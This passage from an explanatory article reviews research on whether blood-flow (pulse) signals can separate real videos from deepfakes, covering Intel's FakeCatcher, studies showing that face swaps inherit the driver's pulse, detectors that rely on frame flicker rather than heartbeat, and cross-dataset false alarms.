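Some of the harm comes from faked detection results, not detector errors. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* describes how people on X dismissed photographs from the war as fake using heatmaps, coloured overlays that are supposed to mark suspicious parts of a picture. The heatmaps appear to be fabricated. More accurate detectors would not prevent this abuse, and might make forged results more persuasive.

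Detection tools' mistakes are easier to correct when outsiders can find them. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's AI detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

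## Whether blood flow still separates real from fake (2022 to 2026)

When Intel launched FakeCatcher, Demir told VentureBeat that nobody could outwit it for the moment, but the Forrester analyst Rowan Curran predicted in the same article "a long evolutionary arms race" over telling human-made material from AI-generated material.

Demir said a forger could not train a generator to fool FakeCatcher by adding the detector's verdict to the loss, a number that measures how far the generator's output falls short of the goal. During training, software works backwards through the calculation of the loss to find which adjustments to the network would lower it. Every step must therefore be differentiable, meaning that a slight change in the input has a calculable effect on the output, and Demir said FakeCatcher's signal extraction is not. The forger could try to train a differentiable imitation of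 the extraction instead, but she said that would take huge collections of pulse recordings, and the existing ones covered only 30 or 40 people.

The 2020 paper was more cautious. Ciftci and Demir proposed a future "BioGAN", a generator trained to preserve biological signals, and wrote that it "puts an expiration date on this work". They called a differentiable version of their signal processing "not straightforward", which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. Both versions of the argument also cover only forgers who deliberately train against the detector. They don't address the possibility that a fake might have a pulse for some other reason, or that the detector might be responding to something other than a pulse.

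### What the detector responds to

In Ciftci and Demir's own test on matched pairs, colour changes too fast for any human heart separated originals from fakes better than changes in the heart-rate band did. The slowest changes scored 80.58%, and those just above the heart-rate band scored 88.21%, almost as high as the heart-rate band itself. The comparison favours the fastest band, which is about five times as wide as the heart-rate band and so contains more information. But a method that works with colour changes of almost any speed is not specifically a test for a heartbeat.

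The two researchers reported finding no clear frequency range where noise from the forging process collected, so they used all frequencies.

D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues (2023), in *On using rPPG signals for DeepFake detection*, measured how much the heartbeat contributes to detection. They took uncompressed webcam videos of eight people wearing pulse sensors and used the free program FaceSwap to put each person's face on all the others, training the swapping network to two levels of quality. They also made heavily compressed copies of the originals and the swaps. Without compression, the pulse was clear in the originals and much weaker in the swaps, although the better swaps kept a trace of it. In the heavily compressed copies, they found no reliable difference in pulse strength between real and fake videos.

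They then ran a detector from their own group that, like FakeCatcher, checks whether signals from different patches of skin agree. They gave it either the heart-rate frequencies alone (0.75 to 4 hertz) or everything except those frequencies. On uncompressed video, it did better without the heart-rate frequencies. On compressed video, it generally did better with the heart-rate frequencies alone, perhaps because compression had smoothed away the other traces of forgery.

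This is more encouraging for pulse-based detection than the paper's subtitle, "a cautionary note", suggests, because most online video is compressed. But the study used only eight people, one swapping program and one detector, which is a narrow basis for any conclusion. D'Amelio and colleagues advised that heart-rate information "should be handled with care" in real-world conditions.

### Fakes that inherit a pulse

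In April 2025, Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues in Berlin reported in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* that a fake can carry a real person's heartbeat. They filmed 12 people in a studio under even white light and measured the pulse of some of them with sensors. They made 858 face swaps from 156 original videos, using a network with one encoder and two decoders. They made another 32 with DeepFaceLive, a free program that swaps faces in real time.

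To measure heart rate, the researchers aligned the face in every frame, averaged its colour and looked for the strongest rhythm between 42 and 180 beats a minute. They analysed each video in ten-second windows and subtracted any rhythm that also appeared in the background, which could come from the camera or compression.

Heart rates estimated from real videos differed from the sensor readings by 1.80 beats a minute on average. The average difference was 1.85 for the main set of fakes and 3.24 for the DeepFaceLive fakes. For the fakes, the sensor had measured the person in the driver video, whose face the software replaced.

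Heart rates in the fakes also tended to rise and fall with the driver's. The median correlation was 0.55 for the main set and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. One likely reason the main set's correlation was only moderate, despite its small average error, is that a seated person's heart rate changes little, so small measurement errors can hide the changes.

Nobody had trained these generators against a detector or given them pulse recordings to imitate. A face-swapping network redraws each frame from the matching frame of the driver video, and the faint colour change apparently carries over along with the expression. Demir may be right about differentiability, but that would not stop a pulse from carrying over this way. The finding also contradicts her earlier statement to Binghamton University that deepfakes contain no pulse information. Seibold and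 colleagues add that other researchers had already put pulses into synthetic faces on purpose, citing a 2019 paper by Ciftci and Yin, two of FakeCatcher's three authors.

The inherited pulse was weaker than the original and was sometimes lost. In fakes from FaceForensics++, its correlation with the driver's pulse ranged from -0.23 to 0.91.

This does not show that FakeCatcher would fail, because Seibold and colleagues did not run it. They also measured a single pulse for the whole face, whereas FakeCatcher checks whether the pulse is consistent across 32 regions. A fake might pass if the swap carries the same rhythm to every region, but FakeCatcher should still detect it if the swap distorts the rhythm differently across regions.

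The Berlin team thinks local differences in blood flow remain useful. Blood reaches some parts of the face slightly later than others, and Peter Eisert, one of the authors, said in Scimex's *The tell-tale heart* that current deepfakes do not reproduce realistic variations in this flow. The team's first detector based on local blood flow had an AUROC of 87.4%. AUROC, or AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a random fake video a higher fakeness score than a random real one. Guessing gives 50% (0.5), and a perfect detector scores 100% (1). Intel's 96% measures accuracy instead, so the two figures cannot be compared. The researchers called their result preliminary, and it came from a subset of their own studio videos.

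Some press reports misdescribed the experiment. Popular Science's *Scientists warn deepfakes are about to become undetectable* and PetaPixel's *Scientists Say Deepfakes Can Take on Human Heartbeats* (2025) reported that pulse-based detectors had classified the fakes as real. The researchers tested no existing detector, and their own program measured heart rates without labelling videos real or fake. BBC Science Focus called that program a deepfake detector and suggested that the finding could make some of the most advanced detectors "essentially useless". The researchers' own institute, Fraunhofer HHI, also exaggerated the result. Its *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025) said that the heart rate patterns "matched exactly", but the median correlation was only 0.55.

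A search found no published reply from Demir or Ciftci. Eisert's view of the future is close to Curran's. He told BBC Science Focus that a detector that worked well two years ago can fail completely today. He puts more hope in cryptographic proof that nobody has altered a recording.

A larger study, *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir, 2026), also found that part of the pulse survives a face swap. It used two collections of videos with sensor readings, covering 39 and 42 people, about the size Demir had described in 2022. Its heart-rate estimates were off by 3.13 beats a minute in real videos and 5.70 in face swaps. The error rose to 12.51 in motion transfers, in which software animates one person's face with movements from a video of someone else.

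Yang and colleagues compared the motion-transfer fakes only with the pulse of the person shown. Their figure is good evidence that this pulse had largely disappeared, but the fakes might still have contained the pulse of the person who supplied the movements.

### Fakes with no pulse to inherit

Talking-face generators need only a photograph and a sound recording. There is no driver video whose pulse could carry over into the fake, so pulse-based detection should work best on these fakes. *PulseGuard* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) tested this on seven such generators from Celeb-DF++. DeepFakesON-Phys, the older heartbeat detector, had an AUC of 0.576, little better than guessing. Its developers had reported 0.999 on face swaps. Part of the drop may come from its face-detection software, which works poorly on turned heads.

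Harraq and Aldwairi's new detector, trained on talking faces, scored 0.826. Its score ranged from 0.937 on the easiest generator to 0.617 on the hardest, and averaged 0.754 on generators it wasn't trained on. When they set it to misjudge real and fake clips at equal rates, it got about a quarter of each wrong.

They warned that the signal it used might not come from a heartbeat. Four months later, in *Pulse or Provenance?*, they reported that the signal in detectors of this kind mostly does not come from a heartbeat. They measured chrominance with the published method FakeCatcher uses and trained a small network on one averaged signal per video. Then they repeated the test on a patch of background, and on the face with only some frequencies kept. The table gives the AUC for each version.

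| Kind of fake | Face | Background | Face, heart-rate band (0.7 to 4 Hz) | Face, faster band (4 to 12 Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking faces | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.943 | 0.992 |
| Photographs animated by another video | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 0.996 |
| Face swaps in Celeb-DF++ | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.547 | 0.798 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.637 |

The background has no blood flow, but it was as useful as the skin for detecting fake talking-face videos. Ciftci and Demir had not run their detector on whole frames, reasoning that the background contains no biological signal. If the fakes were detectable because they lacked a heartbeat, a program built to extract a pulse should have beaten the cruder chrominance signal, but it scored only 0.869. The faster band may have an advantage because it is more than twice as wide as the heart-rate band. But when the researchers compared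 bands of equal width, the chrominance detectors again did not depend especially on heart-rate frequencies.

The network probably detects fakes by their flicker. Shuffling the frames cut its score on talking faces to 0.521, so it depends on how colour changes from one frame to the next. To test whether animating a still picture adds this flicker, Harraq and Aldwairi used two programs to recreate each of 199 real videos by animating its first frame. The network distinguished these copies from the originals with AUCs between 0.767 and 0.931. When one of the programs instead rebuilt every frame from itself, the score was 0.582, close to guessing. The researchers hypothesise that a generator animating a photograph makes small colour errors in each frame, with nothing to keep them consistent, but they could not test this without access to the generators' inner workings.

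Flicker is a legitimate clue for a detector to use, but it comes from the way current generators work. A better generator could remove it without imitating biology, so the lack of pulse data is a weaker defence than Demir suggested.

The results for face swaps are harder to apply to FakeCatcher. On FaceForensics++, the heart-rate band scored 0.500, no better than chance, while Ciftci and Demir reported 94.65% accuracy on the same collection. FakeCatcher compares many regions of the face, which may preserve information that a single average loses. The choice of clips also affects the score. Harraq and Aldwairi's score on FaceForensics++ rose from 0.694 to 0.901 when they took clips from the full length of each real video but only the opening of each fake.

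Their most worrying result was that the face-based detectors, after training on Celeb-DF++, labelled more than 99% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake. The detectors had largely learned to recognise one collection of real videos and treat most others as forgeries. The problem also affects methods that don't use pulse signals. A detector built on CLIP, a general image-recognition network, wrongly flagged at least 86% of the same videos.

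FakeCatcher could have a milder form of this fault, which would be another possible explanation for the BBC's false positives. Ciftci and Demir's results limit how severe it can be. After training on Celeb-DF, their detector misclassified 25 of the 142 videos in the Deep Fakes Dataset. Even if all 25 were false alarms, it passed nearly two-thirds of the real videos. The same training gave a less reassuring 83.10% accuracy on FaceForensics++. If that test had the collection's usual four fakes for each original, the detector could have flagged more than four in five real videos and still got that score.

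### Other detectors, and FakeCatcher today

Recent fakes are difficult for detectors of every kind. Harraq and Aldwairi's *PulseGuard* paper cites the benchmark published with Celeb-DF++, which covers 22 forgery methods. The best single detector in that benchmark, Effort, had an AUC of 0.830 across face swaps, animated photographs and talking faces. On talking faces alone, existing detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.70. Researchers made these fakes for testing rather than collecting them from the internet.

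Live video adds further difficulties. In Fraunhofer's *a real time warning system for fake videoconferences*, published in August 2026, the forensics researcher Martin Steinebach said that compression removes the image artefacts many earlier detectors relied on. A detector for video calls must also avoid false alarms from blur filters, changing light and background movement. Flicker is only partly resistant to compression. When Harraq and Aldwairi heavily compressed their talking-face videos, the AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.857, though retraining on compressed video raised it to 0.931.

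It is unclear whether Intel still offers FakeCatcher. Intel's *Certified Human* page describes it as a technology that Xeon processors "now use", but the page is undated. Demir has left Intel, and a speaker biography from Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes her as founder and chief executive of Cauth AI. Another version of the biography still gives FakeCatcher's accuracy as 96%. Anyone offered the detector now would need to know when its developers last retrained it, and on which generators.
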